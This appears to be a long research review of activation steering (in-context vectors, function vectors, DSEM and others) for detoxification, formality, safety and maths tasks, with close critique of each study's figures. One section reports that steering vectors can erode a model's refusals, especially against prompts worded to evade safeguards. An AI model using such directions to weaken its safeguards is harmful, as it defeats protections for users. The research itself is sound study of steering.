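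The rule does limit how much this could matter. Suppose only 60% of the outputs passed and the rest count as failures. The sentiment score would then be 52%, still more than twice the unsteered 24%, but the detoxification score would be 58%, below the unsteered 67%. So the ICV made positive replies more common whatever the true share was, but whether it improved detoxification depends on the share of outputs that passed, which is missing.

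The function vector's detoxification score is also uncertain, because it varied by 33 points in either direction across random seeds, a range that includes the unsteered score. On reviews the variation was under two points, so the finding that function vectors did worse than no steering is firmer there.

It is also unclear which model produced the detoxification figures. The table has Llama 2 7B in its column header but Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, in its caption. Pythia also appears in the caption for the broken detoxification samples. Both are pretrained models of about the same size without chat training, so the discrepancy doesn't change the general conclusion, but any citation of the 96.2% as a Llama 2 result should mention it.

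### Plain pairs steer less and read better

For the main comparison, Brumley and colleagues went back to the original method's plain pairs, each made up of a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite. This made the outputs much more fluent but weakened the steering somewhat. ICVs still beat function vectors on both tasks, and the best vectors usually affected fluency only slightly.

The question-and-answer format may do more damage because the toxic sentence appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels. The resulting vector is mostly the difference between a polite, complete rewrite and a few random words. It may contain little about toxicity, since neither answer is toxic.

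Brumley and colleagues suggest instead that ICVs overfit to the form of the examples and work well only on prompts that closely resemble them. This fits the strong steering, because the test prompts used the same question-and-answer layout. It fits the broken text less well, because if unfamiliar prompts caused the damage, the format that matched the test prompts should have caused less of it than the plain pairs.

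A simpler possibility is that the two kinds of pair fall at different points on the same trade-off between steering and text quality. Testing this would require plotting the score against fluency for each format over a range of strengths, rather than comparing only the best vector from each. If the question-and-answer curve lay below the other at every level of fluency, the format itself would be worse.

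### Tuning and placement

The comparison with function vectors was uneven because Brumley and colleagues tuned only the ICVs. They explain that Todd and colleagues never claimed a function vector's strength could be varied, and that varying it made the text incoherent. Brumley and colleagues also tried changing the number of shuffled prompts used to rank attention heads, which took a lot of computing and made no significant difference.

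These are fair reasons for leaving function vectors alone, but picking the best of many ICVs still biases the comparison towards ICVs. When results vary by chance, the best of many candidates usually owes part of its score to luck. The normal remedy is to choose the vector on one set of test cases and score it on another, but Brumley and colleagues do not describe doing this.

How well function vectors work also depends on the layer where they are added. In their original tests, which were mostly mapping tasks, they worked best a third of the way up the model. On the behavioural tasks, moving the vector to the single middle layer raised the average score by 10.36%, compared with a gain of up to 21.36% from the two middle layers. The main comparison therefore placed function vectors at a layer better suited to mapping tasks than to behavioural ones.

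Better placement probably would not have changed the winner. In the appendix table, function vectors average 28% over the two tasks, ICVs 91% and the unsteered model 45%. If the 21.36% gain is in percentage points, the function vectors' average would rise to 49%, and if it is relative, to only 34%. These estimates are rough, because the ICV scores come from the format that damaged the text and the layer experiment may have used a different model for detoxification, but the gap is wide enough to allow for a good deal of error. Better placement does cast doubt on the stronger claim that function vectors can't carry tone at all, because at the right layers they carry some of it, as Brumley and colleagues say.

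### What the classifiers leave out

Neither classifier compares the output with the input. A reply about the weather would pass the detoxification test, and any cheerful sentence would pass the sentiment test. This matters less for reviews, because the task is to reverse the opinion. The car rental reply does so point by point, replacing high prices and clueless staff with great deals and knowledgeable staff. The missing comparison matters a great deal for detoxification, because a useful system would remove the abuse and keep what the speaker meant, as the people who wrote the ParaDetox rewrites did.

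Work on other style changes usually scores meaning separately from style. For example, *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) uses one classifier to decide whether a rewritten sentence is formal and three other measures to compare its content with another text. One of these, the Mutual Implication Score, estimates whether each of two sentences follows from the other, so an unrelated reply would score badly even if it were polite.

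### The choice of pairs

ICVs extracted from different sets of pairs had very different effects, even with the same number of pairs and the same strength. Brumley and colleagues saw this most clearly on reviews, where some sets produced vectors that didn't steer the model at all. With only a few pairs, a single unusually large difference may cause this.

Other steering vectors have similar problems. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites the Brumley study and other evidence that the effect of steering varies by behaviour and that steering sometimes backfires. The paper examines contrastive activation addition, which averages the activation differences between contrastive pairs, on 36 sets of two-choice questions.

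Checking the pairs before steering would help. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tested whether the separation between the hidden states of the wanted and unwanted texts predicts how well a vector will work, again for vectors made by averaging. Simple measures of separation were consistently related to the vector's later performance, across several model families and after allowing for the main confounding factors. If the same holds for ICVs, a researcher could draw several sets of pairs and discard those whose states overlap, without generating any text. Nobody seems to have tried this with the principal direction, which can differ from the shift between the two kinds of text even when their states separate well.

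### An independent test on formality

*Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) compared ICVs with its own method. The tests used 700 toxic sentences from ParaDetox, and GYAFC, a collection of informal sentences with formal rewrites, split by topic into family relationships and music. The models were the chat version of Llama 2 7B and Google's newer Gemma 2 9B.

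The study adds a content check and a prompting baseline, both missing from the Brumley comparison. The content check uses BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching the internal representations of their words. The baseline uses ordinary demonstrations in the prompt, which an ICV is supposed to replace. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of outputs judged toxic or formal, followed by the BERTScore. Low toxicity and high formality are good. DSEM is the new method.

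| Model and method | Toxic | Formal (family) | Formal (music) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, input only | 39.0 / 90.8 | 39.8 / 92.2 | 40.6 / 92.3 |
| Llama 2, 10 demonstrations | 25.9 / 41.0 | 51.6 / 66.7 | 53.6 / 70.8 |
| Llama 2, ICV from 10 pairs | 24.9 / 91.1 | 50.3 / 91.3 | 66.8 / 91.7 |
| Llama 2, ICV from 100 pairs | 18.4 / 90.8 | 69.4 / 91.5 | 55.7 / 91.6 |
| Llama 2, DSEM from 100 pairs | 15.7 / 90.9 | 85.0 / 92.1 | 83.6 / 92.2 |
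| Gemma 2, input only | 44.3 / 83.8 | 28.7 / 82.6 | 27.5 / 80.1 |
| Gemma 2, 10 demonstrations | 14.0 / 89.0 | 83.1 / 90.6 | 83.4 / 90.2 |
| Gemma 2, ICV from 10 pairs | 6.7 / 85.5 | 51.8 / 86.6 | 76.2 / 85.5 |
| Gemma 2, ICV from 100 pairs | 5.7 / 84.6 | 85.4 / 86.2 | 78.1 / 84.0 |
| Gemma 2, DSEM from 100 pairs | 4.3 / 88.2 | 97.8 / 90.3 | 94.5 / 90.4 |

ICVs reduced toxicity and increased formality in every case on both models. These results are better evidence that ICVs can change tone than the appendix scores of Brumley and colleagues, because the outputs had BERTScores around 90. Text that had collapsed into repetition would be unlikely to score that high.

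It is harder to say whether ICVs are better than demonstrations. On Llama 2, the outputs from ten demonstrations had a BERTScore of only 41 on the toxic sentences, which makes ICVs look much better. But even unrelated English sentences seldom score that low, and an empty output scores zero, so many of the replies to those long prompts were probably empty or nearly empty. If so, the baseline failed for reasons that have little to do with style.

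On Gemma 2 the demonstrations worked properly, and the results were mixed. With ten examples each, the ICV left fewer toxic outputs than the demonstrations (7% against 14%) but made far fewer family sentences formal (52% against 83%). Its BERTScores were three to five points lower on all three sets, so it also seems to have kept less of the content. With 100 pairs, the ICV caught up with the ten demonstrations on the family sentences but not on music. Do and colleagues don't report a prompt with 100 demonstrations, so the two methods can't be compared at that size.

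More pairs did not always help. On Llama 2, going from ten pairs to 100 raised formality from 50% to 69% on the family sentences but lowered it from 67% to 56% on the music sentences. The results may again have depended on which pairs were drawn, or the strength that suited ten pairs may have been wrong for 100.

The BERTScore check also has a weakness, since a model can score well by copying its input. Do and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 on 100 pairs with LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute. On the music sentences, the fine-tuned model had the highest BERTScore of any method, 94.4, but only 6% of its outputs were formal, as one would expect if it mostly repeated the informal input. The two numbers in each cell therefore need to be read together, and neither directly measures fluency.

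The toxicity figures from Do and colleagues also can't be compared directly with those from Brumley and colleagues. Do and colleagues count a sentence as safe only if the classifier gives it a safety score above 0.9, while Brumley and colleagues count it as unsafe only if its probability of being unsafe is above 0.9. A sentence that the classifier finds equally likely to be safe or unsafe would therefore count as safe only in the Brumley study.

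### Different shifts for different sentences

DSEM did better than ICVs on both toxicity and formality throughout this test. Do and colleagues attribute the ICV's weaker results to its use of one vector for every input and every word. DSEM instead stores the difference vector of each demonstration, together with progressively longer openings of the wanted sentence. While the model writes, DSEM finds the stored inputs most like the current one, then the stored openings most like the text so far, and averages their vectors. It mixes this average with an ICV computed from all the pairs, giving the ICV more weight when the match is uncertain, so that the ICV serves as a fallback for sentences unlike any in the store. It repeats the search after a few more tokens.

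This method requires a search during generation and a store that grows with the number of examples, so it loses some of the appeal of a single vector. The same people also developed the new method and ran the baseline, and such comparisons tend to favour the new method.

In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that shifting every state by the mean difference makes sense if the toxic and neutral states form two clouds of the same shape in different places, but real hidden states often form several clusters. Their method groups each set into clusters, matches toxic clusters with neutral ones, and moves each state by a blend of the shifts between matched clusters, weighted towards nearby clusters.

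They tested this on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations and compared it with Linear-AcT, which learns one simple transformation for all inputs. On Llama 3 8B, a classifier found 4.8% of continuations toxic without steering, 1.9% with Linear-AcT and 1.2% with the cluster method. A language model used as a judge gave 14.6%, 7.7% and 4.8% for the same three conditions. Both measures put the conditions in the same order, but the language model's rates were three to four times as high as the classifier's, which is a reason to distrust any single percentage in this field. The steered model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.5% to 64.5%.

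### Toxicity and fluency pull against each other

Papers on detoxification now routinely report how readable the text remains, often by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict. The results show how easily a method can lower toxicity scores by producing bad text. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers only a few attention heads, chosen by an estimate of how much each one causes toxic output, and uses ParaDetox among other data. With 18 heads in the model Mistral 7B, raising the steering strength from 2 to 5 cut the average toxicity score from 0.29 to 0.05, but perplexity rose from 9 to 72 and a language model's rating of fluency fell from 1.79 to 0.30.

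At a gentler setting on Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 0.48 to 0.36, while perplexity rose only from 13.0 to 13.4. This improvement is modest beside the jump from 67% to 96% in the Brumley appendix, though the two are on different scales. The nearly unchanged perplexity is evidence that the text stayed intact, which the Brumley result lacks. But perplexity is an imperfect check, because a model may assign low perplexity to endless repetition.

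Wang and colleagues also asked two people to rate 60 outputs without telling them which method had produced each one. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for the original model and 0.184 for the steered one. If each method supplied all 60 outputs, the difference amounts to three or four outputs, too few to be strong evidence. Fluency fell slightly, from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. On another dataset, steering vectors adapted to each input gave slightly lower toxicity than a single vector (0.173 versus 0.183) but higher perplexity (14.8 versus 13.0), so adapting the vector isn't necessarily an improvement if fluency also matters.

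In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) compare steering vectors with other kinds of methods on 1,199 especially provocative prompts. They generated three continuations per prompt with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019 for which most of the methods they compared were built. Without intervention, 64% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. DeStein, which steers with vectors from toxic and non-toxic text, cut this to 6% but raised perplexity from 4.1 to 8.7. Toxification Reversal, another steering method, cut it to 32% with a perplexity of 6.6.

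Their own approach, TIDE, uses no contrastive pairs. It makes small random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, has the model write a continuation for each version, and sends the continuations to a toxicity scorer. It uses the scores to estimate which way to move the word vectors, moves them slightly, and repeats the process until the toxicity score drops below 0.5. Only 0.3% of prompts then led to a toxic continuation, at a perplexity of 5.5. The comparison favors TIDE because the same scorer guides the search and scores the result, though TIDE kept its advantage when Saglam and Kalogerias evaluated the outputs with a different classifier. TIDE is also slow, taking up to nine seconds per prompt, compared with about one second for a method that adjusts word probabilities as the model writes.

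None of these three 2026 studies uses ICVs as a baseline, so the results of Do and colleagues remain the closest thing to a current ranking. In their tests, an ICV clearly reduced toxicity with little compute, but it did worse than a method that adapted its vector to the sentence. On formality, the ten-pair ICV also did worse than ten ordinary demonstrations when the model could use them properly.

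## Safer answers to harmful requests and to disturbing maths problems

Changing the wording is mostly enough to remove insults from a sentence, but when someone asks for help with a crime, a polite answer can do as much harm as a rude one. Researchers who use ICVs for such requests therefore pair an unsafe answer with a safe answer to the same question.

### Harmful requests

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues built an ICV from about 30 harmful questions. They tested it on the chat version of Llama 2 and on Mistral 7B, using five sets of harmful requests.

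The ICV is only half of their method. The other half changes the model's weights before anyone uses it. They train a copy of the model on harmful material and subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The result is a direction in weight space that makes the model more harmful, so they move the model the opposite way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{harm}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_{\text{harm}}$ for those of the harmful copy, and $\gamma$ for the size of the edit. The idea resembles steering but, unlike an ICV, needs a training run.

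The percentages of harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, show how much the ICV does without the edit:

| Model | Unsteered | ICV alone | ICV and weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 19.81 | 14.62 | 6.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.96 | 44.23 | 24.23 |

The ICV alone reduced harmful answers by about a quarter on each model, from 103 to 76 for Llama 2 and from 317 to 230 for Mistral. Mistral still complied with about 44% of the 520 harmful requests, so it wasn't safe by any ordinary standard.

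Adding the weight edit reduced the counts to 32 and 126. More than half of the total improvement on each model therefore appeared only after the edit was added, so citing the 6% as the effect of an ICV overstates it considerably. The ICV's exact share of the improvement can't be determined from these counts, because the two interventions may prevent some of the same harmful answers. The ICV's effect on an already edited model is the difference between the results of the combination and those of the edit alone, which may differ from its effect on an unedited model.

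Hazra and colleagues took the questions for the pairs from a dataset they also used for testing. Questions from one dataset tend to share topics and phrasing, so even if no question was used for both, an ICV may work better on that dataset than on requests from elsewhere. Results on unrelated datasets are a better guide to how it would perform in use.

A low rate of harmful answers also isn't enough, since a model that refused every request would have a rate of zero. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that strengthening any of several vectors that make a model refuse increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. At high strength the vectors were almost indistinguishable in this respect, but at moderate strength they still differed. These vectors were not ICVs, but the same trade-off could easily apply to ICVs. Evaluations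 should therefore test a safety ICV at one fixed strength on both kinds of request, including harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

### Maths problems with harmful stories

The maths experiment by Basu and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty, because refusing to answer counts as a failure. They were concerned that children who type textbook questions into a tutoring program might get a disturbing story repeated back. A program can check the final number in the solution to a school problem exactly, whereas a polite rewrite contains nothing comparable to check.

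Basu and colleagues built a dataset called ToxicGSM from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems. They selected about 4,000 that take two or three steps to solve. A language model without safety training then rewrote each one, keeping the numbers and structure but adding one of nine harmful themes, such as bomb making, fraud, child abuse or invasion of privacy. The researchers kept the roughly 1,920 rewritten problems that Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a capable maths model, solved correctly, and six undergraduates checked these by hand.

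Keeping only solvable problems removes rewrites that no longer make sense, but it also removes valid problems that a model got wrong, perhaps because of the disturbing story. ToxicGSM may therefore understate how much such stories interfere with arithmetic.

In one of the problems, Rachel steals $200 while babysitting and spends a quarter of it on lunch at a gangster's restaurant and half on drugs from a dealer. The unsteered model reaches the right answer, $50, but repeats the theft, the gangster and the drugs. With the safety vector, the model calculates a quarter and a half of $200 as $50 for lunch and $100 for "medicines", and also reaches $50. Changing "drugs" to "medicines" doesn't affect the answer here, but it would matter in a summary of a news report.

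The safety vector is built from harmful questions in the TechHazardQA dataset, each with a toxic and a safe answer. These pairs have nothing to do with school maths, so if the vector works on ToxicGSM, it has carried over to a new kind of text. This is a harder test than drawing the pairs and the test cases from one source. The pairs for the correctness vector are closer to the test problems because they come from GSM8K itself, with wrong answers made by swapping the arithmetic operators.

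### How much accuracy improved

Basu and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion weights, all specially trained for maths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | LlamaMath | DeepSeekMath | Qwen2Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84.90 | 86.98 | 78.18 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 86.35 | 87.76 | 70.89 |
| Instruction and two demonstrations | 42.14 | 60.94 | 4.06 |
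| Safety vector | 88.02 | 87.86 | 78.80 |
| Safety and correctness vectors | 89.84 | 88.23 | 80.83 |

Accuracy rose on all three with the safety vector, so the vector did not make the models refuse many of these problems. Basu and colleagues take the rise as evidence that safety steering improves mathematical reasoning universally.

On 1,920 problems, the safety vector gave LlamaMath a net gain of 60 correct answers, DeepSeekMath 17 and Qwen2Math 12, but chance could explain the two smaller gains. Steering presumably turned some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. If more than about 70 answers changed between right and wrong on DeepSeekMath, a net gain of 17 would be within the range expected from chance. On Qwen2Math, about 36 changes would be enough. The gain on LlamaMath is too large for this explanation, however many answers changed.

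Basu and colleagues chose the vectors' strengths by grid search and reported the settings that did best. They describe no separate set of problems for the search, so they apparently tuned the vectors on the same problems used for scoring, which gave the steered models an advantage over the unsteered ones.

An accuracy of about 85% on 1,920 problems has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If 16 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat the average by about 1.4 points by chance. The actual bias is smaller because all the settings were tested on the same problems and so share much of the error. It could still account for much of DeepSeekMath's 1.3-point gain with both vectors, but not for LlamaMath's 4.9-point gain, and probably not for all of Qwen2Math's 2.7-point gain.

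The chosen settings don't follow a clear pattern across models. The best strength for the safety vector alone was 0.01 on LlamaMath, 0.1 on Qwen2Math and 0.2 on DeepSeekMath, a twentyfold range. When both vectors were used, LlamaMath and Qwen2Math did best with the correctness vector at 0.3, the highest value tried, while DeepSeekMath did best with each vector at 0.1.

### Why the demonstrations did so badly

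With two demonstrations in the prompt, Qwen2Math solved 4% of the problems. Taken at face value, this result strongly favours ICVs over putting demonstrations in the prompt, the method they are meant to replace.

The instruction can't have caused the collapse, because the same instruction without demonstrations gave 71%. Qwen2Math doesn't have a general problem with worked examples either. Basu and colleagues tested the models on ordinary GSM8K problems with eight worked examples in the prompt, and Qwen2Math solved 80% while LlamaMath solved 82%. LlamaMath solved 42% of the ToxicGSM problems after two demonstrations.

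So something about this particular prompt went wrong. The models may have carried on after their answer and written another question. The scoring program looks for a number in the box that maths models are trained to put round their final answer, and if there is none it takes the last number in the text, which could then belong to the wrong problem. Or the safe solutions used as examples may have taught the models a style of answer that the program couldn't read. Looking at a few dozen of the failed outputs would settle it. Until then, the few-shot row is evidence of a bad prompt, and only weak evidence about demonstrations in general. The plain instruction is a more serious alternative to the safety vector. On DeepSeekMath it came within 0.1 points of the vector, and it adds only a few words to the prompt.

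### Why a safety vector might help with arithmetic

Basu and colleagues suggest that disturbing words draw the model's attention away from the numbers, and that the safety vector directs it back. They support this with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each input token contributes to an output. The method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps, measures how sensitive the output is to each token at each step, and adds up the results.

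On LlamaMath, the numbers in the question contributed more to the answer with the safety vector than without it. Basu and colleagues then looked at problems that the model got wrong without the vector and right with it. In these problems, the harmful words and the five tokens on either side of them contributed less to the answer with the vector.

Both findings fit the explanation, but they would probably have appeared even if the explanation were false. The steered model writes explanations with fewer harmful words, so harmful words in the question have less influence on what it writes. That could happen without any effect on the arithmetic. The second analysis also covers only the answers that improved. If the influence of harmful words fell just as much where a right answer became wrong, or where nothing changed, it couldn't be the reason for the improvement. A window of five tokens on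 either side will also often contain a number, as in "Rachel stole $200", so the two measurements partly overlap.

A comparison of the vocabulary has the same limits. Words like "explosives" and "abusive" were typical of the unsteered answers, while "buy", "tomato" and "200" were typical of the steered ones. This is good evidence that the tone changed, but it doesn't help explain why more of the maths answers were correct.

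A more direct test would use the original GSM8K version of each problem, which has the same numbers but no harmful story. If the story distracts the model, accuracy should be higher on the originals, and the safety vector should help much more with the rewritten problems than with the originals. Basu and colleagues say they saw little loss of performance from the harmful stories, so the vector has little lost performance to restore.

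Their check on ordinary GSM8K problems comes closest to this test, and the LlamaMath result supports their explanation. Accuracy was 81.7% with the safety vector and 81.5% without it, as expected if the vector helps only when there is something disturbing to ignore. But the comparison is only approximate, because the prompts in that check contained eight examples and the problems were not matched to those in ToxicGSM.

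Steering may instead have changed the layout of the answers. If the steered model more often put its final number in the box, or stopped as soon as it reached that number, the scoring program would find more correct answers without any better reasoning. Complete gibberish can't explain the difference, because LlamaMath produced it only three times without the vectors and never with them. Subtler failures would need checking by hand, which wouldn't take long with a net difference of 60 problems.

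### What the correctness vector adds

With the correctness vector added, LlamaMath answered 35 more problems correctly, Qwen2Math 39 more and DeepSeekMath seven more. It is unclear how the vector does this. It is the same for every problem, so it can't specify whether to add or multiply in a given case. At most it can make the model more likely to follow some general habit that goes with correct solutions.

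The swapped operators make it hard to tell which habit the vector captures. Swapping the operator in 12 × 10 = 120, for example, can give 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. Wrong solutions made this way will tend to contain more fractions and negative numbers than right ones, and fewer of the round figures that school problems are designed to produce. The vector may therefore point partly towards plausible-looking answers. Maths models rarely make this kind of mistake themselves, so pairs made from a model's own right and wrong attempts at the same problem would be closer to what needs correcting.

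If the vector improved arithmetic in general, it should also help on ordinary problems. These are the percentages correct on GSM8K, each with a standard error of between 1.1 and 1.3 points:

| Method | LlamaMath | DeepSeekMath | Qwen2Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 81.50 | 32.52 | 80.36 |
| Safety vector | 81.65 | 25.09 | 79.68 |
| Both vectors | 80.06 | 36.32 | 79.61 |

LlamaMath and Qwen2Math both scored slightly lower with the two vectors than with none, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The gains on ToxicGSM therefore did not carry over, even though the correctness pairs came from GSM8K.

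DeepSeekMath is the exception, because the safety vector alone lowered its score by more than seven points. That drop is far outside the margin of error and hard to reconcile with Basu and colleagues' summary that performance stayed similar. But the model's scores were strange to begin with, as it solved 87% of the disturbing problems and only a third of the ordinary ones they were based on. Something in the eight-example format must have interfered with its answers, and the vectors may have changed how often that happened rather than how well the model could calculate. On the other benchmarks in the check, which cover competition maths, science and general knowledge, no model's score changed by as much as one point.

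### Whether the explanations became safer

Basu and colleagues measured safety with the Beaver cost model, which was trained to give harmful text a higher score than harmless text. They split each answer into steps, scored every step and added up the scores.

A sum of this kind depends on the answer's length. Harmless steps can score below zero, so an answer with fewer of them gets a higher total and looks less safe, while having fewer harmful steps lowers the total and makes an answer look safer. Since the steered answers were often shorter, part of any change in the total may come from the number of steps. Averaging the scores over the steps would have avoided this.

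By this measure, the vectors made the answers safer for most themes. On LlamaMath and DeepSeekMath, adding the correctness vector to the safety vector improved accuracy but generally made the answers somewhat less safe than with the safety vector alone. On Qwen2Math, using both vectors gave the safest answers for nearly every theme.

Bomb making was the one topic where no version of the method improved the answers. People who read the answers also found that words such as "pimp" and "brothel" had disappeared, but "bombs" and "explosives" remained. Individual answers could still improve, as in Basu and colleagues' example about a man called Galileo, whose hobby is making bombs and who plans to spend $30 a month on explosives instead of $20. Without steering, the model copied out the whole question before solving it. With the safety vector, it went straight to the cost of his "current setup"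 and his "new setup" and never mentioned explosives. Much of the harmful content in the unsteered answer was the question repeated, so an instruction not to restate the question might have removed it just as well.

### Safety and correctness in computer code

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) is a later and more careful test, in programming, of pairing a safety vector with a correctness vector. Yan and Yao steered Llama 3.1 8B away from five kinds of security flaw, such as web pages that let an attacker insert a script. They used mean differences instead of principal directions, and added them to selected attention heads instead of every layer.

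Safety vectors alone made the code more secure but often stopped it from working as intended. In ToxicGSM the safety vector had no such drawback, probably because leaving a gangster out of an explanation doesn't affect the sum, whereas making a program secure means changing what it does.

For the correctness vector, Yan and Yao paired secure programs that worked with secure programs that didn't, so the security difference largely cancelled. They chose the heads for each vector by disabling heads one at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for the better program fell. Security and correctness depended on mostly different heads, so they added each vector at its own set of heads. They also tried a single vector pointing from insecure, broken programs to secure, working ones, but at moderate to high strength it failed on three of the five flaws.

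With the two separate vectors, the share of programs with a detectable flaw fell by 27 percentage points on average, and the share that worked rose by 7.5 points. Results varied considerably between flaws. For the web-page flaw, insecure programs fell from 28 of 51 to 2, but working programs also fell, from 46 to 42. The second vector reduced the loss of working programs caused by the first, but did not always prevent it. As with the maths vectors, the published figures are for the best of many combinations of strength and heads, and most of the flaws had only 51 test questions.

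In the maths method, the two vectors share a fixed length at every layer, so strengthening one weakens the other. These results suggest that adding each vector only at the layers where it has an effect might avoid this.

### Side effects on a model's own safeguards

The vectors described so far were meant to make models safer, but steering for other purposes can make them less safe. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that vectors for traits with no obvious link to safety could make a model markedly more or less willing to answer harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that such changes can happen even when the steering achieves its intended effect.

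The cause appears to be an overlap between directions in the model's hidden states. Models trained to refuse harmful requests have a direction associated with refusing, and a vector for another trait may point partly against it. In five of the six models in the audit, the degree of overlap predicted most of the change in safety. The effect can also be hard to spot in a routine check. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steered models generally still refused ordinary harmful requests like those used to build the vectors, and that the weakness showed mainly with prompts worded to get round the safeguards.

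An obvious remedy is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction, but this restored only some of the lost safety. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead search for the direction whose removal does the most good. If $r$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

$$v^* = v - (r^\top v)\,r$$

For example, if $v = (3, 1)$ and $r = (0, 1)$, the corrected vector is $(3, 0)$. The search looks for an $r$ that brings refusals of harmful requests back to at least their unsteered level, keeps the steered output close to what the original vector produced, and doesn't make the model refuse more harmless requests. When a candidate breaks one of the last two conditions, the program automatically gives that condition more weight.

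Without those conditions, the model's refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points in one test. With them, the corrected vectors brought the average rate of unsafe answers below the unsteered level on two models and within one point of it on the third. The vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect on average. False refusals, measured on harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, rose by at most about three points from the unsteered level.

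Li and Kasneci added mean-difference vectors at one layer. An ICV has a segment at every layer, and each segment could overlap with refusal to a different degree, so the correction would have to cover all of them at once. Anyone who adds an ICV for politeness or a cheerful tone would be wise to check afterwards how the model responds to harmful requests, because scores for toxicity, sentiment and formality would not show a change in those responses.

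## Capital letters, antonyms, synonyms and capital cities

The maths problems specified what to work out, so the vectors only influenced how the model did it. In a mapping task, the prompt may be just the word "old". The vector then has to supply the task, so that the model answers "young" instead of defining the word or starting a story about an old man. Brumley and colleagues tested ICVs and function vectors on four such tasks, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The model had to capitalise the first letter of a word, give its opposite, give a synonym, or name the capital of a country.

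### One accepted answer per word

All four datasets come from Todd and colleagues. The antonym set has 2,398 pairs and the synonym set 2,881, and every word in them is a single token. When a word originally had several answers, such as "difficult" and "complex" as opposites of "simple", GPT-4 picked one and the researchers checked its choice by hand. ChatGPT supplied the words to capitalise and the list of 197 countries with their capitals.

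An answer counts as correct if its first word matches the first word of the listed answer. This rule would accept "San Salvador" as the capital of Costa Rica, because San José also begins with "San". More importantly, it rejects correct answers that start with other words, such as "The opposite of old is young". A chat model tends to reply in sentences, so a low score can mean either that the model didn't recognise the task or that it took a few words to get to the answer. A vector can raise the score by fixing either problem.

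### Three kinds of prompt

The zero-shot prompt, also used in the detoxification tests, is the letter Q followed by the word and the letter A. The second kind of prompt puts three examples with shuffled answers before the question. For antonyms, the examples might pair "old" with "cold", "hot" with "poor" and "rich" with "young", followed by a question about "early". These examples show that the answers are single adjectives but are supposed to hide the rule.

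Shuffled examples don't completely hide the task. In tests by Todd and colleagues, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had an average accuracy of 5.5% across six tasks with no examples and 39.1% with ten shuffled ones. Both figures cover only questions that the model could answer after ten correct examples.

With only three examples, shuffling the answers often leaves some of them correctly paired. Of the six possible orders, one leaves every answer in place and three leave exactly one in place, so four of the six contain at least one correct example. Brumley and colleagues describe a random shuffle and mention no check for such cases. Without one, about a sixth of the shuffled prompts were ordinary demonstrations. The setting therefore tests whether a vector can add to a weak hint, which is easier than conveying the task without any hint.

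The third kind of prompt places the word in an unfinished sentence, such as "When I think of the word 'old', it usually means", taken from the earlier work on function vectors. The right answer counts wherever it appears in the output, because some of the sentences naturally continue with "a" or "the".

### Function vectors win on every task

Function vectors scored higher than ICVs on all four tasks and with all three kinds of prompt, by a margin Brumley and colleagues call significant. The ICVs still generally improved on the unsteered model, and the size of their zero-shot gains surprised the researchers.

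In the same study, the ICVs did worse than a stronger method, but on most tasks they did much better than no steering. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes these results too harshly when it says they show that ICVs "perform poorly" on tasks of this kind. It also gives translation as an example, which the study did not test.

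Function vectors also use far more examples. For each task, Brumley and colleagues averaged the attention heads' outputs over 100 prompts with ten examples each. To rank the heads, they used another 25 shuffled prompts, also with ten examples each. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so inserting each head's average output into each shuffled prompt takes 25,600 runs of the model. An ICV made from five pairs takes ten runs on very short texts, plus the search for a good strength.

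Todd and colleagues average the ranking of heads over many tasks and use the same heads for all of them, so a new task requires only the 100 prompts. With ten examples each, those prompts still have room for 1,000 demonstrations, five times the number of countries in the capitals dataset. Some of the function vectors' advantage may come from averaging over so much data, which reduces the noise from individual words. Giving both methods the same examples would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra data.

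### Capitalisation in detail

Capitalising a word requires no knowledge that Llama 2 could lack, so success depends almost entirely on whether the vector conveys the task. These are the results, apparently for zero-shot prompts:

| Steering | Correct (%) | Different words (%) | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 87.2 | 3.23 |
| Function vector | 97.1 | 87.9 | 3.26 |
| ICV from plain pairs | 25.9 | 87.8 | 3.23 |
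| ICV from question-and-answer pairs | 66.5 | 85.8 | 3.21 |

The unsteered score is surprisingly high for a model that has received no instruction. A reply is marked correct only if it begins with the capitalised word, so the model must have started more than a quarter of its replies that way. A sentence such as "River is a body of flowing water" would count, even though it isn't an attempt at capitalisation. The entropy figures are consistent with replies of this kind, because a value of about 3.2 requires roughly ten words or more, and only the first affects the score.

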